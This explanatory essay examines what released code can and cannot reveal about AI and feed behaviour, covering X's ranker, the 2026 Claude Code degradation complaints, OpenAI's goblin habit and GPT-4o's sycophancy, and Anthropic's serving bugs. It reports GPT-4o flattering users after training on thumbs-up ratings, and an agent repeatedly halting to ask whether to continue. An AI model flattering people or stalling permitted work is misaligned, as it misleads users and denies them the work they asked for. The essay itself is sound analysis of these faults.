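Wiedemann writes in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions "directly revealed preferences for Elon Musk's posts." The labels alone don't support such a strong claim, but measurement can affect a feed indirectly. If managers reject every update that lowers Musk's count, the system will gradually come to favor him even if no line of its code boosts him. The evidence for this would be in the company's records of which updates it rejected and why.

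### A ranker with few readable rules

On January 10, 2026, Musk promised to release X's new feed code within seven days and to repeat the release every four weeks with notes. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X's engineers published the code on January 20. Wiedemann considers the release less transparent than it seems, because a trained model now makes most of the decisions that readable rules used to make.

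According to X (2026), in the description that accompanies the code, a feed starts with two sets of candidate posts. One set comes from accounts that the user follows. A retrieval model finds the other by comparing a numerical summary of the user's history with summaries of posts from across X. Software removes duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share, report or otherwise react to each remaining post. The feed combines these estimates as

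$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

where $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the estimated probability of a reaction and $w_i$ is a coefficient that X chooses. Likes and shares count in a post's favor, while blocks and reports count against it. Further rules reduce the scores of repeated authors and adjust those of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. So although X writes that it has removed every "hand-engineered feature," some human decisions remain in the coefficients, filters and later adjustments.

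The coefficients can reverse the ranking of two posts. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian report on an August 2026 release, values copying a post's link at 40 times a like. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a copied link, while post B has a 5% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a copied link. If a like is worth 1 point, A scores 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and B scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. If both actions counted equally, A would rank higher, with 0.101 to B's 0.055. Until August, readers had the formula but not the coefficients needed for this calculation.

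They also lacked the trained model. Its learned weights could favor an author without any line of code mentioning that person, so searching the code for Musk's name would no longer be a good test. With the production weights, an outsider could give the model the same post under different authors and compare the scores. X's transformer scores each post independently of the other candidates, so those candidates couldn't cause a difference.

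On May 15, 2026, X added a small trained model and a program that runs retrieval and ranking from start to finish. The model has two transformer layers, four attention heads (the parts that relate items in the input to one another) and summaries 256 numbers long, and it comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. With this release, outsiders can check that the published pipeline works and see how changes to the input affect the output. But as with BlenderBot 3's smaller versions, a bias missing from the small model could still exist in the one X uses.

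X didn't keep to the four-week schedule. Updates were due in February, March, April and early May, but the project's description in May lists only one update, dated May 15, about 16 weeks after the first release. A copy of the repository made after that update has only three commits in its history, too few for the original release and four updates. Hutchinson (2026) also noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

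The next substantial release came on August 13. Antipov reports that it included working coefficients and the code that determines whether X hides a post, and Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, also describes the filter system. This made the release much more useful for checking claims about suppressed posts. But the August coefficients can explain why a user's posts lost their audience in June only if X was already using them then.

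### Measuring what users see

Researchers can also study the feed without any code, by comparing what it shows with what users would otherwise have seen. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that the ranking system chose for 806 Twitter users in February 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts each user followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the system chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46% of those the system chose and 38% of the newest ones.

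The audit found a difference in which posts were selected, and the code suggests a possible mechanism. A system that ranks posts higher when it predicts replies and shares will favor angry posts if anger makes people reply and share, even if no engineer wrote a rule about anger. To confirm this, someone with the model and its inputs would have to lower the coefficients for replies and shares, rank the same posts again and see whether the difference shrank. The audit predates the 2026 ranker, so its percentages can't be assumed to apply to the current feed.

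In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X during the 2024 US election*, Graham and Andrejevic (2024) looked for favoritism toward Musk by comparing engagement with his posts to engagement with those of other prominent accounts. They found a sudden shift around July 13, 2024, when views of Musk's posts rose by about 138% and reposts by about 238%. Musk endorsed Donald Trump after the assassination attempt on Trump on July 13, so public interest could account for much of the increase. The comparison accounts make it less likely that public interest explains all of it, but they don't rule that out, because none of them belonged to X's owner as he entered the campaign.

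Code could distinguish between these explanations if it included a dated record of what ran that week. A new multiplier for Musk's posts on July 13 would be strong evidence of a boost. The public code dated mostly from 2023, so the lack of such a multiplier there is almost no evidence that X wasn't using one that week.

### Checking the public copy against the servers

Musk seems to have recognized this problem. In July 2026 he promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that he also said outside reviewers would check whether the running system matched the public code. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) reports that, by July 25, X had not named the auditors, explained how the audit would work, or said whether it would keep the released code up to date.

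Such an audit would have to cover more than the source code. Reviewers could build the program from the public files and compare it with the one on X's servers, but the same program ranks posts differently if someone changes its coefficients or replaces its model. They would also need to compare the coefficients and the model, then check that the public version gives the same scores on a sample of real requests.

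Prompts are short text files, which makes them easier to check. After the July failure, Willison suggested that xAI automatically update its repository whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would remove the delay of copying files by hand, but it might not have revealed the old block, because other software added those lines on the way to the model. A safer method would be to record the complete text just before the model receives it, remove users' private messages, and publish any instructions that differ from the repository.

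The checks would also have to be frequent. Monday night's update was active for only 16 hours. An auditor who inspected the bot at one random moment in a 30-day month would have had about a 2% chance of seeing it.

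## Code on the user's machine: the Claude Code complaints of 2026

Claude Code's harness runs on users' own computers, so they can identify it without an auditor. They can take the program apart, record what it sends to Anthropic and read the logs it leaves on their disks, but they can't inspect the model or the servers. Many users had reason to investigate in spring 2026. By late April, Fortune (2026) reported that power users had canceled subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's replies to complaints.

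People often merged the complaint that paid plans ran out of usage too quickly with the complaint that Claude Code had become worse at programming. Users can test the first by counting tokens, but testing the second requires a measure of good work, which is much harder to agree on.

### Why a repeated prompt is cheap

The model keeps no memory between requests, so the harness resends the whole conversation each time. In a long session, that can mean 100,000 tokens of old text followed by one new line. Prompt caching lets the servers store the results of processing one request and reuse them for the next, up to the first point where the two texts differ. They can't reuse results beyond that point because the model's processing of each token depends on everything before it. Changing one character near the top therefore forces the servers to reprocess all the text that follows.

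Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) for Claude Code records that on February 13, engineers moved the date out of the system prompt so that more requests would hit the cache. With the date in the prompt, every conversation that ran past midnight would have stopped matching its cached copy.

Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's review of the affair, lists the cache prices. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the normal input price. Writing to it costs 1.25 times the normal price for a copy that lasts five minutes, or twice the normal price for one that lasts an hour. So 100,000 tokens of old text cost as much as 10,000 ordinary input tokens if the request hits the cache, and 12.5 or 20 times as much as that if it misses, depending on how long the new copy lasts. Subscribers pay a flat fee, but misses use up their allowance faster.

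### Taking the program apart

In late March, a Reddit user called skibidi-toaleta-2137 reported two cache bugs in Claude Code after several days of reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the copy its maker distributes. According to PiunikaWeb, the user opened the 228-megabyte program with Ghidra and radare2, tools that translate machine code into a form programmers can follow, and put a proxy between the program and Anthropic's servers to record the traffic. The user could then look for a suspect routine in the translated code and check the recorded requests to see whether it was active. The user also posted a script so that others could check the result.

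One reported bug was in the standalone version of Claude Code, which searched each request for a billing marker and replaced it before sending. If the conversation also contained the marker, the program could replace that copy instead, altering earlier text. The version run through npx didn't do this, so comparing the two was a rough test of the replacement's effect. PiunikaWeb writes that any mention of billing could trigger the bug, but a literal search would seem to need the marker's exact text. In that case, the bug would have affected few people other than those discussing it with Claude Code.

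The other reported bug affected anyone who resumed an old session. According to the Reddit user, it made the whole conversation history miss the cache every time.

Anthropic confirmed the resume bug in its April 1 change log and traced it to version 2.1.69, released on March 5. But the entry describes a narrower problem than the Reddit report does. It limits the bug to a full miss on the first request after resuming, for users with deferred tools (which load only when needed), custom agents or MCP servers (which connect Claude Code to outside tools and data). Many heavy users probably had at least one of these, so the limit to the first request matters more than the limit to certain users.

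Suppose someone resumes a session and makes 20 requests, each with 100,000 tokens of old text. If all 20 hit the cache, the old text costs the same as 200,000 ordinary tokens. One miss raises that to 315,000 or 390,000, depending on the type of cache. The session then costs up to twice as much, but according to the Reddit report, conversations cost 10 to 20 times more. A user who was away longer than the cache lasts would have paid for the miss even without the bug.

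The log has no entry for the billing marker up to April 18. On April 17, Anthropic changed Claude Code to start a compiled program instead of bundled JavaScript, which probably made the comparison between the two versions harder to repeat.

### What the leaked source added

Outsiders could read the harness's code from March 31, because Anthropic had included a source map, a file that links compressed code to the original, in a package it published. Agent Hypervisor relays an analysis of the leaked code, which found two more features that could invalidate the cache. One attaches anti-abuse data that changes with every request. The other, controlled by a flag, adds varying fake tool definitions to the prompt to make the model harder to copy.

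Both features were present, but whether they did any harm depends on where the data sits in the request and whether the flag was on. One user's figures suggest that the cache wasn't generally broken. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), Ben Vanik, a compiler engineer, estimated that his March usage would have cost $42,121 at list prices, for 62.6 million output tokens and 20.5 billion input tokens. Subtracting the cost of the output, at $75 per million tokens, leaves about $1.82 per million input tokens. A cache read cost $1.50 per million and a write $18.75, so about 98% of the input must have come from the cache. If every request had missed the cache, the average would have been close to $18.75.

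### Four explanations for the vanishing allowance

| Began | Possible cause | Main support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 5 | Resumed sessions miss the cache on the first request | Change log, April 1 |
| March 6 | Much more of the cached text expires after five minutes instead of an hour | A user's logs of 119,866 requests |
| March 13 | Conversations of up to a million tokens become the default on some plans | Anthropic staff, April 12 to 13 |
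| March 26 | A bug keeps deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Anthropic's post-mortem, April 23 |

Sean Swanson, the user who analyzed the 119,866 requests, found that every cache write from February 1 to March 5 used the one-hour cache, and that from March 8 between 83% and 93% used the five-minute cache. Jarred Sumner of Anthropic replied that the change saved money overall, because many requests are never followed by another and don't need to be cached for an hour. Even if it saved money on average, the change could still hurt a developer who stops to think for ten minutes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, added that the main agent still used the one-hour cache and that its helper agents used the shorter one. He also disclosed that turning off telemetry, the usage data the program reports to Anthropic, switched users to the five-minute cache. The change log lists a fix for this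 on April 14.

Anthropic's explanations changed. In March, the company cited demand at peak hours. Agent Hypervisor records that on April 12 to 13, Cherny blamed cache misses in very long conversations and said the team had ruled out other faults in the harness. Ten days later, Anthropic said in its post-mortem that it believed the reasoning bug, a harness fault, had led to the reports about limits. Engineers had fixed that bug on April 10, before Cherny's statement.

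The reasoning bug is hard to blame for all the complaints, because some of them probably came before it. The bug shipped on March 26. PiunikaWeb reported the Reddit user's several days of work at the end of the month, after it had covered complaints about limits and, a few days later, Anthropic's peak-hour explanation. All of that would be hard to fit into five days. According to the post-mortem, another change also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. If that was true of customers' sessions as well as Anthropic's own, the bug can't have emptied most people's allowances. The Reddit user was right to suspect the cache, but the complaints probably came from the combined effect of the several changes in the table.

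### The report from AMD

The complaint about quality became famous on April 2, when Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub page. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo and Vanik had been using Claude Code on compilers and graphics drivers, and Laurenzo now called it unusable for complex engineering. The evidence was Vanik's logs from January 30 to April 1, which held 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Claude wrote the report on these logs.

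The main measure was how many files the model read per edit. A careful programmer reads related code and tests before changing anything, and the model seemed to have stopped doing so. It averaged 6.6 reads per edit from January 30 to February 12 and 2.0 from March 8 to 23. Between the same periods, the share of changes that rewrote a whole file rose from 4.9% to 10%, and Vanik's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls. These figures come from logged events, so they don't depend on Claude's assessment of its own work.

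Some of the report's other findings are weaker than they look. One is that the share of edits to files the model hadn't read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, where "hadn't read" means the file wasn't in the model's recent tool history. A change log entry for April 1 implies that the edit tool required an earlier read until then, so the model had probably opened many of these files much earlier in the session. The sample from the good period is also small. Its 72 unread edits were 6.2% of the total, so it had about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the bad period.

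Vanik also wrote a script that ran whenever the model was about to stop working. If the model's last message contained a phrase such as "should I continue," the script made it carry on. The script caught 173 such messages from March 8 to 25 and none before that. But Vanik added each phrase after a specific incident, and according to the report, the script was unnecessary during the good period, so it may not have been running then. Searching the older logs for the same phrases would show whether the behavior was new.

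The most quoted figure, an 80-fold rise in requests from February to March for about the same number of user prompts, is doubtful. The percentages in the report imply about 16,000 tool calls in the good period alone, but the report lists fewer than 1,600 requests for January and February together. That would mean at least ten tool calls per request, compared with fewer than two in March. The February log is probably missing most of its requests.

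The report also infers that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. In the later logs, typical reasoning was 8.8 times as long in the hour with the longest reasoning as in the hour with the shortest, up from 2.6 times in the earlier logs. But the highest figure came from 1 a.m., which had only 13 blocks of reasoning. Excluding that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, brings the ratio back to 2.6.

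### Did hidden reasoning mean less reasoning?

Claude can write out its reasoning, called thinking, before it answers or uses a tool, and Claude Code used to show this text. In Vanik's logs, all of it was visible until March 4. Some thinking blocks were hidden from March 5, 58% were hidden on March 8, and all were hidden by March 12. Other users reported a drop in quality on March 8, and the report cited the matching dates as a sign that Anthropic had cut the reasoning and hidden the evidence.

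The report estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from the signature, a field that still arrived with every block. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's extended thinking* that the signature holds the reasoning in encrypted form, so longer reasoning should give a longer signature. In 7,146 blocks that had both the reasoning text and a signature, their lengths had a correlation of 0.971, where 1 would mean that one predicts the other perfectly. By this estimate, typical reasoning fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March, and was about 600 after the text had disappeared.

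Cherny answered on April 6 and repeated the reply on the forum Hacker News as bcherny. He said hiding the thinking was a display change that "does not impact thinking itself" and saved time because the servers no longer had to produce summaries. He also warned that anyone analyzing local logs would find no thinking there even though the model had done some.

The report's own numbers support Cherny on this point. About nine-tenths of the decline in length had happened by late February, when all the reasoning was still visible, and the estimate didn't fall any further once the text was hidden. But the same decline counts against the claim that the reasoning hadn't changed.

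Outsiders could test Cherny's claim more directly. *Extended thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, explains that users see a summary but pay for all of the reasoning. A user could run the same tasks many times with the summaries on and off and compare how many output tokens Anthropic billed. If hiding the text also shortened the reasoning, Anthropic would bill fewer tokens with the summaries off. The user would have to take the token counts from the servers' replies, because Claude Code's local logs held provisional counts until April 8, according to the change log.

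Cherny attributed the decline in reasoning to two other changes. On February 9, with the new model Opus 4.6, Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model adjust how much it reasons at each turn instead of giving it a fixed budget. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting from high to medium. Cherny suggested turning effort back up and closed the issue. Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings had made a difference in earlier tests.

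Later the same day, Cherny read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had all used high effort. The turns in which the model invented facts, such as a software version number, contained no reasoning, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning and suggested switching it off. One person who tried this reported a huge improvement, but the user who supplied the transcripts soon sent new failures that had occurred with adaptive thinking off. Nobody had therefore shown that the missing reasoning was the deciding factor in the original failures, although it was present in them.

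### The three causes in the post-mortem

In its post-mortem, published on April 23, Anthropic blamed three changes to Claude Code. The company says it could immediately rule out its servers, where faults had degraded Claude's replies in 2025.

On March 4, engineers made medium effort the default because high effort sometimes ran so long that the program seemed frozen. In their tests, medium effort had slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. Agent Hypervisor says that Anthropic didn't tell users, but the change log announced the new default that day.

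According to the post-mortem, Anthropic reversed this on April 7, but the change log shows that the reversal covered only company plans and customers who pay by usage. Individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans had to wait for *anthropics/claude-code v2.1.117*, which ClaudeKit's *Claude Code 2.1.117* (2026) dates to April 22, the day before the post-mortem.

The March 26 change was supposed to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so that the reasons for earlier edits stay available to the model. When a user comes back after more than an hour, the cache has expired and the servers have to process everything again. Engineers decided to shrink that one request by leaving out old reasoning.

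If a developer left a session at noon and returned at 1:30, Claude Code added an instruction to the next request for the servers to keep only the latest block of reasoning. It should have done this once, but because of the bug it added the instruction to every request until the developer closed the program. Each new block of reasoning replaced the one before it, so the model could see the edits it had made but not its reasons for them. If the developer sent a message while the model was using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning about the current task. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. The deletions also changed the old text in each request, so those requests missed the cache.

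This fault was unusually easy to observe from outside, because the instruction left the user's own computer with every request. A proxy like the one the Reddit user had set up could have recorded it. The code that leaked on March 31 probably contained the bug too, since the bug had been introduced five days earlier and engineers didn't fix it until April 10. The change log would not have helped, because it lists neither the change nor the repair. In November, however, Anthropic (2026) used the change log to warn that resuming some older conversations could again drop earlier thinking.

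Someone reading the leaked code might still have missed the bug, because it arose from the way the harness and the servers worked together, and outsiders had only the harness. Anthropic later gave the faulty changes to its automatic code reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, and Opus 4.6 didn't.

Anthropic's tests missed the bug for several reasons. It appeared only after an hour of inactivity, which automated tests rarely include. Many employees were using internal builds with features under test, and one internal experiment with message queues made the bug hard to reproduce. Engineers also tried the public build, but a change in how the program displayed thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Even Anthropic had trouble matching the software it examined to the software that failed,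 and it has promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version.

The April 16 change added an instruction to the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. Several weeks of tests had found no harm. Engineers then removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on April 20. A 3% drop on one test among many is weak evidence of serious damage, but the instruction was easy to remove.

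### Checking the dates

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | Changes that week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 26 | 21.8 | Logs start January 30 |
| February 2 | 6.3 | Opus 4.6 released |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Medium effort; hiding begins |
| March 9 | 2.2 | Hiding complete; million-token conversations |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
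| March 23 | 2.0 | Reasoning bug |
| March 30 | 1.6 | Logs end April 1 |

The prompt line of April 16 can't have caused anything in Laurenzo's issue, which was two weeks old by then. The reasoning bug overlaps only the last week of the logs, and the ratio of reads to edits barely moved. Medium effort may have contributed to the decline in March, but most of the drop came earlier. The ratio fell from 6.6 to an average of 2.8 for February 13 to March 7, more than four-fifths of the total drop to 2.0, and it was already that low two weeks before the default changed.

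Of the changes Anthropic made, adaptive thinking best fits the February drop, and the visible reasoning became shorter at about the same time. The new model had come out only four days before adaptive thinking, though, so the logs aren't enough to separate their effects. The post-mortem mentions neither as a cause, but it was written to explain complaints from the previous month, so the omission doesn't rule them out for February.

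Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at a time in February, on two parts of a compiler project, to running five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. More sessions and less supervision could explain some of the trouble in March, but this expansion also came too late to explain the February drop. Getting past the start of a task could have lowered the ratio sooner, because programmers read a lot at first and edit more once they know the code. The ratio of 21.8 in the first few days looks like the start of a task.

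Laurenzo and Vanik were right that Claude Code was behaving differently for them and to reject a change of settings as the whole answer. They were probably wrong that the hiding concealed a cut made at the same time. Cherny was probably right about the hiding, but he closed the issue too early, while the reasoning bug was still active. When a user asked whether he knew of any internal change that could have caused the decline, he said there was none, which may have been true as far as he knew that day.

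It is still unclear what happened in mid-February. Vanik could have tested whether adaptive thinking was a cause by restoring his code to its state in early February and giving Claude Code the same tasks many times, with adaptive thinking switched off in half the runs. If Claude Code read more files per edit and passed more of the project's tests without adaptive thinking, the feature would be at least part of the cause. Everything needed for this test was on his computer except Opus 4.6, which Anthropic can change or withdraw.

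## Causes in training and serving that released code does not show

Codex, OpenAI's counterpart to Claude Code, is open source, so anyone could read its instructions without a leak. In late April 2026, readers found an instruction in the entry for the model GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. Willison (2026) quoted the line on April 28, and Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* noted that it appeared twice. The entries for earlier models did not include it.

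### What the goblin line proved

Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post in which the business professor Ethan Mollick reasoned that companies usually keep such prompts as short as possible, so GPT-5.5 would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction not to. His inference was sound, since someone at OpenAI must have seen the habit often enough to write that instruction.

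OpenAI later said it had noticed the habit after launching GPT-5.1 the previous November, and that the habit may have begun earlier. The older entries were less reliable because they made it seem new.

The line also did not show where the habit came from. As with xAI's patches to Grok's prompt, OpenAI could have added the same words whether the goblins came from old web pages, a training reward or a joke in some other prompt. Gizmodo considered whether the words were canaries, planted to detect tampering with the prompt, but thought canary words would be more random. Others suspected a publicity stunt, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, denied it.

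The best outside clue came from Barron Roth, a Google employee, who posted logs of an agent that had used the word "goblin" several times in a day. Roth's agent used GPT-5.5 but ran in a different harness, OpenClaw. Codex's instructions couldn't have supplied the word, so the most likely source was the model itself. Pash replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the line.

OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the line. The command copies the GPT-5.5 instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line containing "goblins," and launches Codex with the rest. Anyone can use it to run the same tasks with and without the line, a proper ablation of the prompt. Each version would need many runs because the fault is intermittent. If goblins did return, the user would know that the line had been suppressing them, but not why the model mentioned them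 in the first place.

### A reward for playful answers

OpenAI published its explanation, *Where the goblins came from* (2026), on April 29. The company blamed reinforcement learning, the method Facebook had used on its negotiating agents. OpenAI scores its models' answers with several reward signals, and one encouraged a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In the prompt for this personality, OpenAI asked for "playful use of language."

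OpenAI first noticed that the goblins were concentrated among users of this personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its goblin mentions. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, so the rates of mentions per response had a ratio of

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

A Nerdy response thus contained about 78 times as many goblins, on average, as any other response. (A response with three goblins counts three times here, so the share of responses with at least one goblin may differ by less.)

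The prompt alone might explain much of that difference, because a model told to be playful will probably mention more goblins. To look for an effect of training, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin." The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

If the reward had no such tendency, about half the datasets should have leaned each way. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that can produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 leaning toward creatures. A fair coin tossed 21 times lands heads 16 or more times only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless the datasets overlapped heavily. The percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

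The reward may not have responded to the word "goblin" itself. Playful answers probably contain more goblins, so a reward for playfulness would favor answers with goblins even if the word had no effect on the score. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and scoring them again. Whether or not the word itself affected the score, training would have made it more common, because training reinforces everything in a high-scoring answer.

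### How the goblins spread

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, if mentions per 100 responses doubled from 7.8 to 15.6 with the prompt, they might have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 without it.

This could have happened in two ways. The same weights produce every personality's answers, so an adjustment made for one can affect the others. OpenAI also reuses answers from reinforcement learning as examples in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given text. A rewarded answer that mentions a goblin can therefore become training data for the next model, which then mentions goblins more often, and some of those mentions go back into the data. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples that mentioned goblins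 and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think that the reused answers mattered. They taught small open models to mention goblins, using several persona prompts that included a line from Nerdy.

| Training on goblin examples | Goblins under the persona prompt used in training | Goblins under other prompts |
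| --- | --- | --- |
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

A habit learned under a persona can apparently stay almost entirely within that persona, so the spread at OpenAI needs an explanation. If old Nerdy answers entered general training data without the Nerdy prompt, they would have had the same effect as the training with no system prompt, and habits from later persona training would have spread further. But Zhao and colleagues trained much smaller models, using examples instead of rewards, so this is only an analogy.

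### The test OpenAI didn't report

To show that the Nerdy reward was decisive, OpenAI would have to train two copies of a model from the same starting point, one with the reward and one without it, and compare how often each mentions goblins when neither is given the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI reports no such comparison. Training a full model twice is expensive, but a short run of reinforcement learning or a smaller model could provide useful evidence.

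Events since then are a poor substitute. When OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned goblins less. The ratio above predicts a drop of about two-thirds if former Nerdy users started getting ordinary answers, so the drop confirms the prompt's effect but is not evidence about the reward. GPT-5.5 is more informative because it never had the Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. The prompt can't explain that, but the training data can, because OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause.

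For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out data with creature words. If goblins disappear from a later model's output, the filter could be the reason, even if the reward had no effect. OpenAI's explanation is still probably right, since the audit, the spread during training and the contaminated data all fit it. But outsiders can't check any of this evidence, because the reward program, the datasets and the intermediate versions of the model are private.

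### When GPT-4o began flattering people

A year earlier, outsiders had mistakenly traced a fault that came from training to a prompt. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Friday, April 25, 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, including when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

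Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of GPT-4o's system prompt from before and after Sunday's change. The old prompt included the instruction to "try to match the user's vibe," while the new one included an instruction to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery." Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI had also just posted that the company "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects." This evidence made the prompt seem to be the cause of the sycophancy, and MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* repeated that it may have been.

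Willison later added a correction. OpenAI had said that the phrase wasn't the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary measure. Other observers reported that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer, and this evidence was more useful because it didn't depend on OpenAI. If the phrase was already there while the model behaved well, it can't explain the sudden change by itself, though it could have made a newly trained model worse.

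OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said only that the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later, on May 2, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

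A made-up example shows how adding a useful signal can lead training to favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. This can happen even if nobody meant to reward flattery, and both signals may be sensible on their own.

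The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that each "may have played a part" when combined. It called this an early assessment and published no test that removed the ratings signal alone. Because the rollback reversed every part of the update at once, it is good evidence that the update caused the problem, but weak evidence that any particular change did.

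OpenAI's tests before launch had a related weakness. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, but one of the trial's measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. A model that won approval through flattery would therefore have looked like an improvement. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers thought it felt "slightly off."

### Three faults on Anthropic's servers

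Faults in serving can also lie outside the released code. In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports speculation that Anthropic was throttling the service or had quietly changed its models. Anthropic blamed three faults in the serving stack, whereas it attributed the Claude Code complaints of 2026 to harness and prompt changes.

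The first fault sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour, on August 31, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of status notices, dates the fault from August 5 to September 4 and describes its reach only as "a small percentage" of requests.

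The misrouted requests apparently went to servers meant for very long conversations. *Anthropic full postmortem* (2025), an engineer's commentary on the company's account, adds that routing was "sticky," so an affected session tended to stay affected. It doesn't quantify this, but stickiness would greatly change what users saw. If each request in that worst hour had been routed independently, 97% of people who sent 20 requests would have had at least one misrouted. With perfectly sticky routing, 16% of them would have had all 20 misrouted and everyone else none, so two users could have honestly disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

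The second fault was a wrong setting on servers that used TPUs, Google's AI chips. It made the software select tokens to which the model had assigned very low probabilities, so users saw odd characters or broken code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2. The third was an error in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for a chip, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

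### How a compiler error changed the next word

Before drawing the next token, serving software usually keeps only the tokens the model scored highest, a step called top-k selection.

Finding the exact top scores takes time, so software for TPUs can use an approximation. It splits the scores into buckets, keeps the highest score in each bucket, and chooses the top k from those. This can drop a high-scoring token that shares a bucket with a higher-scoring one. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains that the software uses enough buckets to find, on average, a chosen share of the true top scores. When the method works properly, it may drop the second-best token but never the best one, because the best token has the highest score in whatever bucket it is in.

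The compiler error broke the step that lists the highest-scoring tokens. According to *Anthropic full postmortem*, the chips held token scores in a 16-bit number format and combined them in a 32-bit format, and the mismatch exposed the error. Near the number 10, the 16-bit format can store only multiples of 1/16, so scores of 10.01 and 10.03 both become 10, while the 32-bit format keeps them different. If one part of a calculation uses the rounded scores and another uses the precise ones, they can give different results for which token scored highest, and the right token may drop off the list.

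Suppose a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 90%, "a" 5%, and all other tokens the remaining 5%. If "Paris" drops off the list of candidates, the software has to choose from the rest, and the probability of "a" rises to 50%. The user doesn't see the correct answer, even though the weights gave it the highest probability.

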